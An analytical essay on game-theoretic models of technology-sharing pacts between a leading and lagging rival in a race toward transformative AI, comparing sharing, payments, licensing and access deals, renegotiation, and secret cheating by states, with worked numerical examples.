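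The income from ordinary discoveries, α, has the clearest effect, since a higher α increases what each side gains by breaking the pact. When α is 0.5, the pact holds at every gap of two or more. At 0.6 it holds from two to five, at 0.7 only at two and three, and at 0.9 only at two. Above about 1.03, the pact holds at no gap. Ordinary discoveries are then so profitable that the leader will give one up only if the laggard is close behind, but a laggard that close would rather race.

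The chance that a discovery is the milestone, θ, matters because the laggard never receives the leader's last discovery. Missing one discovery matters little if the laggard receives many others first, but when the milestone is near, it gives up its own research for very little. In the example, if θ were above about 0.37, the laggard would refuse the pact whatever the gap between the rivals. By this calculation, θ must be low enough for there to be any gap at which the laggard would cooperate, though Stafford and Trager write that there is always one.

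With α at 0.9, a distant laggard stops researching of its own accord if the pace of discovery, ν, is below about 0.15. The Hopeless Laggard effect then applies, and a large gap is enough to prevent a race. Above that level, faster discovery does not always help the pact. It holds at a gap of one when ν is 0.25 and at a gap of two when ν is 0.4. When ν is 0.5 it holds at no gap, though at a gap of two the laggard gains only about 0.03 by racing. With ν still at 0.5, the pact holds again at a gap of two if κ is lowered to 3.9, and at a gap of three if κ is raised to 5.

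These figures are exact for the model, but its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured α or κ for a real technology. The direction of each effect is robust. As the distance between the rivals grows, the leader has less reason to share and the laggard has more. So if the technology is valuable enough that a hopeless laggard would still pursue it and a safe leader would still hoard it, a pact is possible only at distances in between.

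### Finding the window and staying in it

If gaps could be fractions, the formulas for the original example would allow a pact when the laggard is 1.6 to 2.5 discoveries behind. At the average pace of one discovery every 2.5 periods, that is about four to six periods of research. This range is narrow, and the gap can change while the rivals are still racing.

When the gap is two, there is a 48 per cent chance that one more period of racing will change it, so a gap that suits a pact when talks begin may no longer do so when they end. Chance matters much less once the pact is running, because the leader shares only after making a discovery, and the gap returns to two each time. If transfers followed a fixed calendar instead, a lucky leader would pull away and an unlucky one would lose its lead.

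The terms could also be adjusted to suit the gap. A leader that is three discoveries ahead could hand over one at the start, which would reduce the gap to two, where the pact holds. The leader would gain by doing this, because a pact from two ahead is worth 37.18 to it, while keeping the discovery and racing from three ahead is worth 36.3. A leader that is four ahead would have to hand over two discoveries at once, and would lose more by doing so than it would gain from the pact.

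Alternatively, a distant laggard could pay the leader a regular fee, as a licensee does. In the example, a fee of 0.2 a period makes up the difference between what the leader gains from the extra discovery (0.45) and what it loses from the laggard's failures (0.25), so the leader would share at any distance. The fee would lower the laggard's value from the pact to −4.68, still well above the −8.19 it expects from racing three steps behind. The upper edge of the window therefore depends partly on the one-for-one terms.

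The lower edge is harder to move. A laggard one step behind would need a supplement worth 4.06 to stay out of the race, but the leader can promise at most 3.27 in steady payments before it would rather withhold a discovery and race. If the leader could be bound to share the last discovery as well, the pact's value to the laggard would rise to 1.48, still just short of the 1.65 it expects from the race. Rivals this close may therefore have to race until one pulls ahead.

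Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion for firms that slow down together. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it unless safety is too far behind. Once level, the two firms stay level and develop at a safe pace. In the sharing model, however, two level rivals each expect 12.87 from a race, and there would be no leader to share. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't need each other's discoveries as a reward for slowing down, because the danger of going too fast already gives them a reason to do so.

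### When the rivals misjudge the gap

The model assumes that both sides know the gap exactly. In the example, an error of one step can end a pact that would otherwise hold. If the true gap is two, a leader that believes it is three ahead stops sharing, and a laggard that believes it is only one behind starts to race. Being unsure of the gap does less damage than being wrong about it. A leader unsure whether it is two or three ahead keeps the pact unless it puts the chance of three above about 62 per cent. A laggard unsure whether it is one or two behind keeps it unless it puts the chance of one above about 36 per cent.

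Misjudging the gap therefore harms the pact only when one side overestimates its own position. Underestimating it can even sustain a pact that accurate knowledge would break. A leader three ahead that thinks it is only two ahead keeps sharing, and a laggard one behind that thinks it is two behind stays out.

Information has mixed effects in other models too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance as they compete for a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing the rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. A state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which makes the race safer. It also finds that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. Under a sharing pact, a leader that overestimates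 its rival is more likely to keep its word. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about relative capability would also make a moratorium easier to sustain, but their model does not include it.

Even with a correct count of discoveries, a country can misjudge how long it has to respond. Gan calls the visible gap a poor measure of that time because computing power keeps growing while both sides pause. In Gan's illustration, a follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After both sides have honoured a pause for two years, the follower would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months from the start.

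In a sharing pact the leader keeps moving, so these times do not apply directly. But if a laggard builds up computing power while it stays out of the race, the same gap becomes easier to close, which is like having a smaller gap in the model. This gives the leader more reason to go on sharing and the laggard more reason to stop waiting. A pact that began well inside the window could fall below its lower edge even if the count of discoveries stayed at two.

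How real laggards behave when they are losing is also uncertain. In the sharing model, distance makes a laggard easier to satisfy, and Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard which is not very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, found that unsafe development became attractive to people playing a simplified AI race when it offered them a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their measured taste for risk did not significantly predict these choices once the experimenters controlled for players' position in the race and what had happened earlier.

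The experiment included no sharing pact, so it does not show that a distant laggard would reject one. It does cast doubt on the assumption that a laggard's research is equally dangerous at every gap. If a state that is far behind cuts corners, the expected harm from its failures rises, and reducing that harm is the leader's only reason to share with a rival that cannot win. A desperate laggard could therefore get a deal that a careful one would not. In the example, the leader would share at any distance once its expected harm from the laggard's failures was 0.45 a period instead of 0.25.

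## Why sharing can hold where payment unravels

A leader that wants its rival out of the race could offer money instead of technology. Money is easier to count than discoveries, and paying it gives the rival no technical knowledge. But the promise to pay, like a promise to share, would have to be self-enforcing.

A single large payment fails whether it comes early or late. In the draft's example, a laggard two discoveries behind expects −4.65 from a race and −37.39 from sitting out with nothing, so it would need at least 32.74 to stay out. If the leader pays that sum today, the laggard keeps the money whatever it does next. Racing is still worth 32.74 more to it than sitting out, so it races. If the leader promises to pay after reaching the milestone, the laggard will no longer be able to threaten to race by then, and the leader will keep its money. Stafford and Trager conclude that lump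 sums don't work unless some authority can enforce the contract.

### Instalments and the drop-out point

The leader could instead pay the laggard a little each period and stop if the laggard does any research. The laggard then has a reason to stay out for as long as it expects more payments. But the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap grows. As it grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and is willing to pay less to prevent one. If the race is limited, there is also a gap at which the laggard would quit without payment, and once the gap reaches that size, the leader has no reason to pay.

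In a toy example, the laggard would drop out of a race at a gap of four. At a gap of three, racing is worth 3 more to it than sitting out unpaid. The difference is 5 at a gap of two and 8 at a gap of one. The leader is willing to pay 1 per period to prevent a race, and it pays at the end of each period, when it knows whether it has made a discovery. The discount factor is 0.95, and we ignore the chance that a discovery is the milestone.

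Suppose the gap is three, the largest at which the leader might pay, and discovery is fast, with a chance of 0.5 each period. If the laggard waits, it has an even chance of receiving 1 this period and being in the same position next period. Otherwise the gap reaches four and the payments end. The value of waiting is therefore W = 0.5(1 + 0.95W), or about 0.95. Racing is worth 3, so the laggard races.

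The leader won't pay at a gap of three, because it knows the laggard will race then whether paid or not. At a gap of two, the laggard can therefore expect payments only until the leader's next discovery, after which it will have to race from further behind. Waiting is worth 3.7 to the laggard and racing is worth 5, so it races at two as well. The same reasoning applies at a gap of one, so the laggard races from the start and the leader never pays.

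If discovery is slow, with a chance of 0.1 each period, a laggard three behind can expect an average of nine more payments instead of one. These are worth 6.2, so it waits. The leader will therefore pay at a gap of three, which gives the laggard even more to gain from waiting at smaller gaps.

| Gap | Racing | Waiting, fast discovery | Waiting, slow discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 6.2 |
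| 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.5 | 14.1 |

When discovery is slow, the payments still end once the gap reaches four, but by then the laggard has collected enough to make the wait worthwhile. To keep the laggard in the deal at a gap of three, the leader would need to pay only 0.48 a period if discovery is slow, but 3.15 if it is fast. In this example, the deal survives if the chance of a discovery is below about 22 per cent a period. The example assumes that racing is worth the same at both speeds, which would not be true in the full model.

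Suppose the leader gave the laggard knowledge instead of money, worth 1 a period on average. If the gap began at two, it would stay at two, so the leader would get no closer to a point where it could safely stop. The transfers would be worth 20 to the laggard at either speed, compared with 5 from racing.

### Which bargain works where

Stafford and Trager solved a version of their model in which the leader transfers wealth instead of technology. For some parameter values both kinds of deal enforce themselves, for others only payment does, and for others only sharing does. Only sharing works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the milestone is probably far off. Fast discovery makes payments unravel, as in the toy case, but doesn't affect the gap under a sharing pact. When the milestone is distant, the laggard can expect to receive many discoveries before the arrangement ends.

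The draft's main example is one where payment does better than sharing. With α at 0.9, the laggard would race however far behind it was, so the leader never reaches a point where it can stop paying and still have no rival. We can find the payments that would work from the values already derived. A payment of p at the end of every period in which the race is still open has a present value of 10.9p. A laggard two behind needs 32.74, so p must be at least 3.00. The leader gets 72.16 from researching alone, minus the payments, but only 30.45 from racing a hopeless laggard. It can also keep the current payment if it breaks the deal, so it goes on paying only if

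p ≤ 0.95(72.16 − 10.9p − 30.45),

which means p can be at most 3.49. Any payment between 3.00 and 3.49 therefore works at a gap of two, the only one at which the sharing pact holds, and at every wider gap. Payment can work even at a gap of one, if the leader pays about 4.5 a period until its next discovery and 3.45 after that.

Payment therefore works least well where a distant laggard would give up. Even in a perpetual race, Stafford and Trager find cases where the leader eventually stops paying and a race follows. Such a deal postpones the race, whereas a sharing pact could have prevented it.

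The calculations leave out an advantage of payment. Stafford and Trager point out that a payment deal would better withstand unexpected events that tempted the laggard to start racing again, because the laggard would be further behind each year. This growing gap weakens the leader's reason to pay, but it also protects the leader if the deal collapses.

Bargains over nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) examines whether a state can credibly buy out a rival's nuclear programme in the long run. According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a state that can credibly threaten to build can obtain concessions, but one for which building is too costly may be offered none. The abstract of a talk on the same research, Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), gives one reason states build anyway: they may expect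 to lose the ability later. Such a state resembles the laggard at a gap of three, which races while it still can.

### Knowledge cannot be taken back

Under a payment deal, the leader can stop paying at any time, but the laggard can't recover the discoveries it missed while idle. Under a sharing pact, the leader can't take back what it has taught, and the laggard can return to research from the same distance as before.

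This protects the laggard but limits how fast the leader can share. If the leader handed over everything at once, the two would be level, and the leader would have nothing left to withhold if the laggard went back to research. The leader therefore has to share its knowledge in steps that are small compared with what it has yet to share.

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, give a general model in which two players each choose a level of cooperation that they can raise but never lower. Cooperating harms the player who does it and benefits the other. Disarmament is one of their examples, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild once a state has destroyed them. In an ordinary repeated game, a player punishes a cheat by withdrawing cooperation. In this model, a player can only refuse to increase cooperation, so there must always be further increases left to withhold.

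Suppose each unit of cooperation lowers the giver's payoff by 1 a period and raises the other player's by 2, up to a maximum level of cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, their formula gives a first step of 44 per cent of the maximum, and each later step is 56 per cent as large as the one before. The total rises to 69 per cent, then 83, then 90, but never reaches 100, because neither player would take a final step that earned no further reward. If the discount factor is one half or less, the players never start cooperating.

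When the gains from cooperation taper off smoothly, the players don't get close to the full level. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, the best level for both is 1, but with a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation starts at 0.4 and approaches only 0.8. Near the full level, another joint step brings almost no gain, while a player that skips its own step still avoids a real sacrifice.

The sharing pact matches this setting only on the leader's side. Each handover is permanent, and within the bargain the leader can respond to a breach only by stopping further handovers. But the laggard can reverse its restraint and punish the leader by starting to race, a stronger threat than any available to Lockwood and Thomas's players. Lockwood and Thomas also assume that the players are identical, a restriction they acknowledge, and that each has a fixed amount of cooperation to give. In the sharing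 pact, the leader keeps making discoveries, so its handovers need not shrink. It can hand over one discovery each time and still hold back as many as before.

The size of each transfer still matters. In the draft's example, the leader loses 8.55 by handing over a discovery. If the laggard is hopelessly far behind, keeping the pact going is worth only 6.4 more to the leader than a race, so the leader refuses. If the same knowledge were spread evenly over every period, the leader would lose about 3.2 each time and would hand it over however far behind the laggard was. A wide gap therefore defeats the pact partly because discoveries are handed over whole. A steady flow has its own drawback, because the gap would then drift with the leader's luck.

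Teachers and sellers of knowledge have a similar problem. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Selling Information*, find that a seller can do best by giving away part of the information first and selling the rest little by little. Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, model an expert training a novice who has no money. The novice can leave at any time with everything learned so far, and stays only because there is more to learn. Garicano and Rayo apply the model to international joint ventures, where a local partner could set up on its own but stays while enough technology is still to come.

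The expert in their model could teach everything in the first period, but profits most by first teaching the novice enough to produce 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of full output, and then teaching more over time so that the value of the novice's knowledge grows at the rate of interest. With a discount factor of 0.95, the training takes about 20 periods. If the novice will become a competitor, the expert teaches less at the start.

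In Garicano and Rayo's model, the novice eventually learns everything the expert knows. The expert can safely allow this because the expert collects the novice's output during the training and needs nothing more once it ends. But the leader needs the laggard's restraint until the race is over, so it can't share all its knowledge before then.

### Use without know-how

The leader could also let the laggard use a technology without revealing how it works. Stafford and Trager mention an API, which lets outsiders send requests to software the owner controls. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests the United States could offer other countries monitored access to private AI models, or a share of the financial benefits, in return for agreements on AI.

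Access is useful to the laggard straight away, and the leader can switch it off. A laggard with access to ten discoveries, each worth 0.45 a period to it, would lose 4.5 a period if it were caught doing research. So its reason to keep the deal grows over time as more discoveries are shared. But the laggard does not learn to make anything itself, and the gap in know-how widens just as it does under payment.

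The leader's temptation also grows. Breaking a sharing pact gains it the income from one withheld discovery, because it can't take back what it has already shared, whereas under an access deal it can withdraw all the access it has granted at once. Suppose the leader in the draft's example starts two ahead and grants access to one older discovery for each new one it makes. After its second new discovery, it is four ahead and can deny the laggard two discoveries worth 9 each. Racing from four ahead is worth 28.7 to the leader, so breaking the deal brings it 46.7, compared with 37.18 for keeping it. The laggard can foresee this, so by the same backward reasoning as in the toy case, it would race from the beginning.

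Lockwood and Thomas find that players can sustain cooperation more easily when they can reverse it a little, because each can then punish the other more severely. That result depends on both players being able to retaliate. In an access deal, the leader's power to retaliate grows with every discovery, while the laggard's threat to race gets weaker.

The leader could limit the access so that its value stayed at about 3 a period instead of growing. The access would then be a payment in kind and would work in the same cases as money. Sharing know-how is different because it makes the laggard a stronger competitor if the deal breaks down, and the leader knows this when it decides whether to keep its word.

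### Licences that deter research

Firms sometimes share technology to discourage a rival from inventing its own. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that an established firm may have this reason to license its technology to a potential competitor. Suppose a firm earns 10 from a market it has to itself. A newcomer can spend 2 on research, with an even chance of finding a better method. If it succeeds, it earns 6 and the established firm earns 4. If it fails, it earns nothing and the established firm keeps its 10. After paying for the research, the newcomer gains 1 on average, so it goes ahead, and the established firm's expected earnings fall to 7.

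Suppose the established firm offers a licence that leaves it with 7.5 and gives the newcomer 2.5. The newcomer can still do research, but success would raise its earnings only from 2.5 to 6. An even chance of gaining 3.5 is worth 1.75, less than the 2 that the research costs, so the newcomer stops. Both firms are better off, and together they save that 2. Gallini and Winter call the gain from avoiding wasteful research the *ex ante* incentive to license, and distinguish it from the gain from replacing an inefficient production method.

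If the newcomer had received a cash gift of 2.5 instead, it would have kept the money and done the research anyway, since the research would still have been worth 1 to it. The licence deters research because it provides part of what the research was meant to achieve. It can therefore work even if the established firm makes only one transfer and has no further threat.

The sharing model leaves this effect out. Each further discovery is worth α/2 a period to the laggard, however many it already has, so receiving an older one does not make the next less valuable to it. Receiving one also does not reduce what the laggard would gain from reaching the milestone first. The leader can deter research only with the prospect of future discoveries. If the shared technology met some of the need that drew the laggard to compete, as a licence does for the newcomer, a smaller flow of discoveries might be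 enough to keep it out of the race.

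## Whether the threat to resume racing stays credible

A leader keeps sharing because it expects that withholding a discovery would bring the laggard back into the race. That expectation is sound only if the laggard can restart its research and would want to once the leader has cheated. In the draft's example, a leader two ahead gets 37.18 by keeping the pact. If it withholds a discovery, it gets 36.3 if the laggard races and 81.2 if the laggard stays idle. It therefore keeps the pact only if it thinks the laggard is at least 98 per cent likely to race.

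### Restarting after a long pause

In the model, a state that resumes research after a ten-year pause makes discoveries at the same rate as one that never stopped. Real research depends on people and equipment as well as past results, and during a pause researchers retire or find other work and laboratories age. Some skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by working beside those who have it and cannot get it from a written report. A pact that delivers finished discoveries adds to the laggard's knowledge without giving its researchers any practice.

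Suppose idleness lowers the laggard's chance of a discovery once it restarts. A race is then worth less to the laggard, so it accepts a pact at smaller gaps than before. The leader has less to fear from a race, because the laggard copies fewer of its discoveries and is less likely to overtake it. The leader therefore also stops sharing at smaller gaps, and the range of gaps at which a pact works moves down.

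In the example, the leader is the first to break the pact as the laggard's ability to race decays. At a gap of two, the leader prefers the pact by only 0.84, and solving the race equations again shows that it would start withholding if the laggard's chance of a discovery fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Even if the laggard came back at full strength, needing one period to reassemble its team would make a breach worth 4.4 more to the leader, and the pact would fail at every gap. A pact with a wider margin could survive more decay.

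If the laggard's capacity slowly decays over the years, the leader will eventually stop sharing, and both sides can roughly foresee when. The laggard then has a reason to resume research before that point, so the deal can unravel backward from its expected end, as a stream of payments does.

Erkal and Minehart assume instead that a firm that stops paying for research can never rejoin the race. Under this assumption, a laggard could not enforce a sharing pact. Once it had stopped, the leader would give it nothing, an outcome worth −37.39 in the example, so the laggard would never agree to stop.

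A pact could keep the laggard's capacity alive. Stafford and Trager suggest that it might let the laggard do research in related fields, as long as this did not bring it too close to the milestone. The leader could also share knowledge by training the laggard's scientists. According to a 2004 United Nations report they quote, at least 40 states had the industry and science to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice. A state can evidently give up a weapon without losing the ability to build it, which is known as nuclear latency. But many of those states were running reactors, so their engineers were not idle like the laggard in the model. Permitting such work makes the threat to restart more believable, but it also makes forbidden work harder to recognise.

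### Whether the rivals would really race

A leader that cheats when it is two ahead moves three ahead, and the laggard would then much rather race than sit out with nothing. But both would do better under a restored pact than in a race, so they could negotiate instead. If both expect to settle, a breach no longer carries a penalty.

Subgame perfection excludes threats that one player alone would rather not carry out, but it allows threats that both players would rather drop together. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one course when another course within the same equilibrium would be better for both. The grim trigger fails this test in the small game of holding back or racing, because each state gets 1 a year after a breach, although the same equilibrium includes a course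 that gives each of them 3.

The proposed solution is a temporary punishment that benefits the victim. After a breach, the cheat holds back for a year while the other state races, and then both hold back again. In the small game, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that cheats gains 2 at once but loses 3 a year later. That loss is worth 2.7 today, so cheating leaves the state worse off. The cheat does better to accept its punishment, which gives it 0 that year and 3 in every later year, worth 27 in all. If it refused, it would get 1 that year and face the same punishment the next, worth 25.3 in all. The victim gets 5 instead of 3 in the punishment year, so it has no reason to let the cheat off.

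Farrell and Maskin's general condition follows the same logic. For each player, there must be a punishment that leaves that player worse off than the agreement would, however it responds, and leaves the other player at least as well off as the agreement would. In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The worked example does not depend on that proof. In *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Evans and Maskin (1989) showed that in almost every two-player game, sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test.

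These results concern games that are the same in every period, but a breach in a race can change the gap between leader and laggard. This gives a sharing pact some protection. A leader that cheats and keeps the discovery it withheld is three steps ahead, and with that lead it would cheat again. The laggard therefore has no reason to accept a new pact until the leader hands over what it withheld.

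A breach by the laggard is easier to forgive. Suppose the laggard does one period of research. Unless it alone makes a discovery, the leader can keep the gap at two, and both would rather resume the pact than race. But if the laggard could count on forgiveness in those cases, it would cheat, because a period of research would raise its expected payoff from −2.41 to about −0.5.

In this example, a temporary race would not deter the leader from withholding a discovery. Suppose the two race until the laggard has won back the lost step, and then the pact resumes. This race is worth 34.2 to the leader, against 27.3 for an open-ended one. Adding 9 for the withheld discovery gives 43.2, more than the 37.18 the leader gets by keeping the pact. Raising the harm from losing would not help, because the pact resumes while the leader is still ahead, so it can never lose such a race. The temporary race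 fails as a deterrent at every starting gap.

A fine might work better. The laggard could demand the missing discovery and some money before agreeing to resume the pact. The leader would pay up to 0.84 to avoid an open-ended race. The laggard would be better off with the fine than under the original pact, so it would not want to waive the fine. Demanding an extra discovery instead of money would backfire, because that discovery would reduce the gap to one, where the laggard prefers to race.

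The fine still depends on what happens if the leader refuses to pay. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) shows how a punishment can survive negotiation even when it hurts both players. In its model, one player may propose a new plan after each round, and the other accepts or rejects it. The players can treat an offer to call off the punishment as a new offence. The player who rejects the offer then gets a better future than accepting would have brought, and the player who made it ends up worse off than before, so neither gains by making such an offer.

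In a sharing pact, a leader that proposed returning to the old terms might have to accept harsher ones. Both sides would need to share this understanding before the breach. Safronov and Strulovici model it as a social norm that all players know, but two rival states with little history of dealing with each other may have no such norm.

### Agreeing on how much to share

Rivals have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two deals, each favouring a different state. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, though delay harms both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed deal.

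Suppose the better deal is worth 1 a year to a state, the worse deal 0 and no deal −5. If the states discount the future at 10 per cent a year and don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of one year. At 5 per cent the delay is two years, partly because more patient states mind waiting less.

Fearon finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. Suppose the deal yields benefits of 1 a year for the two states to divide. A state that cheats gets 2 a year until the other side responds, after which the deal breaks down and each state loses 1 a year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, an even split survives only if the response comes within 6.9 years, and an 80–20 split only if it comes within 5.1.

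The terms of a sharing pact could vary in how fast the leader shares or in a fee one side pays the other. At a gap of two in the draft's example, the leader could add benefits worth at most 0.84 before it would rather cheat, and the laggard could give up at most 2.24 before it would rather race. The range of self-enforcing terms is therefore only 3.1 wide, although avoiding the race is worth 14.5 to the two sides together. Fearon notes that when states would keep only one of the possible deals, they have nothing to bargain over. A pact with such a narrow range comes close to that case, so neither side has much to gain by holding out for better terms.

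Waiting is also more dangerous here than in Fearon's model, where the states' positions stay the same while they bargain. Here the race continues during the talks, and the gap may soon move away from two. A leader that holds out for a share of the 3.1 risks losing the 12.3 it would gain from the pact over a race.

A leader that expects its position to improve may hold out anyway. Fearon quotes a June 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. A technology leader could likewise reason that the laggard will accept worse terms once it falls further behind. In the example this would be a mistake, because at a gap of three the laggard could no longer trust the leader to keep the usual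 one-for-one terms.

Making the agreement shorter can reduce the incentive to hold out. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, since they have less to win by waiting. In a sharing pact, however, a fixed end date would let cooperation unravel backward from the last period.

### When both sides can see the finish

When the finish is hidden, as it is in the model, a laggard two steps behind always has about a 24 per cent chance of winning an open race.

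If both sides know that the leader's next discovery will be the milestone, a laggard two discoveries behind must make three before the leader makes one. It has a 37.5 per cent chance of making each of the first two before the leader finishes. If it makes both, the two sides are level and it has an even chance of winning. Its overall chance is about 7 per cent, so the leader has much less reason to keep it out of the race.

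The laggard also has nothing more to gain by waiting, since the leader does not share its last discovery. The laggard's own research is still worthwhile, so it would gain about 5 by resuming research until the end, even with no chance of winning. The leader could offer the two older discoveries that the laggard still lacks, but it would not hand over the second, because it would then have nothing left to withhold and the laggard would start racing.

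The pact breaks down at the final step, which makes it break down at earlier steps too. Once the leader has made its second-to-last discovery, sharing an older one would lower its payoff by 8.55 and the laggard would race anyway, so the leader doesn't share. The laggard foresees this one step earlier and starts to race then, which gives the leader no reason to share at that stage either. If both sides know that the milestone is exactly ten discoveries away, the pact fails at the start. The same pact would hold if neither side knew exactly how far away the milestone was, even if it were still ten discoveries away on average.

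This reasoning requires both sides to know where the race ends and to know that the other knows. Fearon gives little weight to such last-period effects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they can disappear if the assumptions change slightly, for example if there is some doubt about whether both sides know the final date. A sharing pact could likewise last for a while if each side doubted what the other knew.

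A pact can run into trouble even if neither side knows exactly where the race will finish. In the example, the laggard refuses any pact once each discovery has more than about a 37 per cent chance of being the milestone. If both sides expect the chance to rise past that level, they can also expect the pact to end then. Stafford and Trager defend the assumption of a hidden finish for the near term, while nobody knows which steps lead to transformative AI. Their defence is weaker for the last part of the race, when a breach could matter most.

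If ordinary discoveries were worth less, the pact might end without a race, because a laggard with a 7 per cent chance of winning might give up even if the leader shared nothing. But the leader would stop sharing once it expected this, so the laggard would have to decide whether to race earlier, while its chance was still better.

In *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, the published version of their work on licensing, Erkal and Minehart (2014) found that firms usually share less as they approach the market, but that this pattern can also reverse when one firm is better at research than the other. A long pause could create such a difference between the parties to a pact. Near the end of the race, the leader might then find it safer to share with a slower laggard, but it would have less reason to do so without a court to enforce payment.

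### Promises about life after the milestone

A laggard might accept defeat more easily if the leader promised to treat it well afterwards. In the example, losing lowers the laggard's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the leader could credibly promise to halve that loss, the pact would be worth 14.9 to the laggard instead of −2.41. But after the milestone the laggard can no longer race, and racing is its only way in the model to punish a broken promise.

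According to Fearon, threats of retaliation cannot support an agreement that shifts power so far that one side can no longer retaliate. Fearon's example is a civil war in which the factions agree to share power. Whichever faction gains control of the state may be able to destroy or permanently weaken its opponents, so a single breach can leave them unable to retaliate.

The pact could work at a wider range of gaps if the leader promised to treat the laggard well after winning, provided the laggard believed the promise and it applied only if the laggard had kept the pact. At a gap of one, reducing the loser's losses by 0.47 a period would be enough to keep the laggard out of the race. The leader would still share if keeping the promise lowered its own payoff by no more than 0.38 a period after its victory. A cash transfer would fall slightly short because the leader would have to pay the full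 0.47. A concession that helped the loser more than it hurt the winner could work, such as a guarantee not to use the new technology against the loser.

If the loser would be treated well whether or not it had kept the pact, however, the stakes of the race itself are lower. In the example, no gap sustains a pact once the harm to the loser falls to 1 a period.

The leader can make part of its promise believable by fulfilling that part before it wins. After the milestone, the laggard will still have any knowledge and money the leader has already given it. But the leader cannot fulfill a promise about how it will use its new power until it has that power, so the laggard has to judge what the leader will want to do when nobody can stop it.

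## Agreements that cannot be fully checked

In the basic sharing game, each side sees a breach in the period when it happens. Real research is easier to hide. A laggard might continue its research in a laboratory that nobody inspects, as North Korea did when it enriched uranium in secret. A leader might hide a discovery to avoid sharing it. Stafford and Trager examine each kind of concealment in its own version of the model.

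### A laggard that researches in secret

In the hidden-research version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, so it keeps handing over discoveries either way. If the secret research goes well, the laggard may overtake the leader and reach the milestone first. If it goes badly, the leader's deliveries still keep the laggard from falling further behind than it was when the deal began, a protection it would not have in an open race.

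Secrecy also has drawbacks for the laggard. The leader would notice if the laggard put new knowledge to wide use, so the laggard gains nothing from a secret discovery until it abandons the pact and works in the open. If its secret research causes a failure, the leader infers that the laggard has been cheating, and the race begins.

Some secret work is wasted. Suppose the leader has ten discoveries and the laggard has eight. The laggard secretly makes the ninth, and then the leader makes its eleventh and hands over the ninth. The laggard has worked on a discovery it was about to be given, and it is two behind again. Cheating helps the laggard only if it can outpace the leader for long enough to catch up.

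Whether that is worth trying depends partly on φ, the chance that a period of research causes a failure. The draft's example fixes only the expected loss from failures, at 0.25 a period, so failures could be frequent and mild or rare and severe. The table shows the best plan for a laggard two steps behind, assuming that the leader always recognises the laggard's failures.

| Income from a discovery (α) | Chance that a discovery is the milestone (θ) | Secret research pays if φ is below |
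|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Never pays |

The top row is the draft's main example. If one period of research in ten causes a failure, the laggard does best to work in secret until it has drawn level and then race openly. This plan is worth about 2.1 to the laggard, compared with −2.41 for keeping its word. The leader foresees this and never starts sharing. The pact held only at a gap of two in that example, so the option of secret research rules it out at every gap unless research goes wrong almost half the time.

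In the middle row, the laggard's secret discoveries bring in less income once it can use them, so a smaller risk of exposure deters it. In the bottom row, the milestone is also twice as far off on average, so the laggard can expect many more deliveries before it loses. Secret research then leaves it worse off even if its failures never expose it. Doubling the expected cost of failures in the middle row, from 0.25 to 0.5, also makes cheating unprofitable.

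Stafford and Trager's computations also show the laggard cheating and the pact collapsing for some parameter values, but the pact survives if the milestone is likely to be many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging enough. They add that a laggard with no chance of being caught might still prefer to wait, because it will receive the leader's older discoveries without paying for research.

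The weak point is the assumption that secret tests are as dangerous as open ones. A laggard trying to avoid notice would probably test on a small scale, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge, and small tests cause fewer accidents. They expect the result to stay qualitatively the same, since the laggard would still face some risk and have to pay for its research. In the main example, though, a lower chance of failure changes whether a pact is possible. The leader must also be able to tell who caused an accident. If the accident could pass for the leader's own, the leader would learn much less from it.

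Stafford and Trager think the leader would probably notice a large secret programme, because it would have to hire people and buy equipment. They are less worried about small breaches, and suggest that the chance to cheat a little might even draw in a laggard that would otherwise refuse. In the main example, at a gap of one, the laggard needs more to accept the pact than the leader is willing to give up. Tolerating some cheating could therefore secure a pact only if it helped the laggard more than it hurt the leader.

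### A leader that hides its discoveries

One-for-one sharing breaks down if the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, because the leader can withhold discoveries and claim it has made none. In the hidden-discoveries version, the leader therefore shares one discovery every K periods. If it misses a delivery, or if the laggard does any research, the states race permanently.

The laggard now only has to count deliveries. But the leader's discoveries come at unpredictable times, so the gap between the two varies by chance. If the leader goes too long without a discovery, the gap closes and the leader has nothing new left to share.

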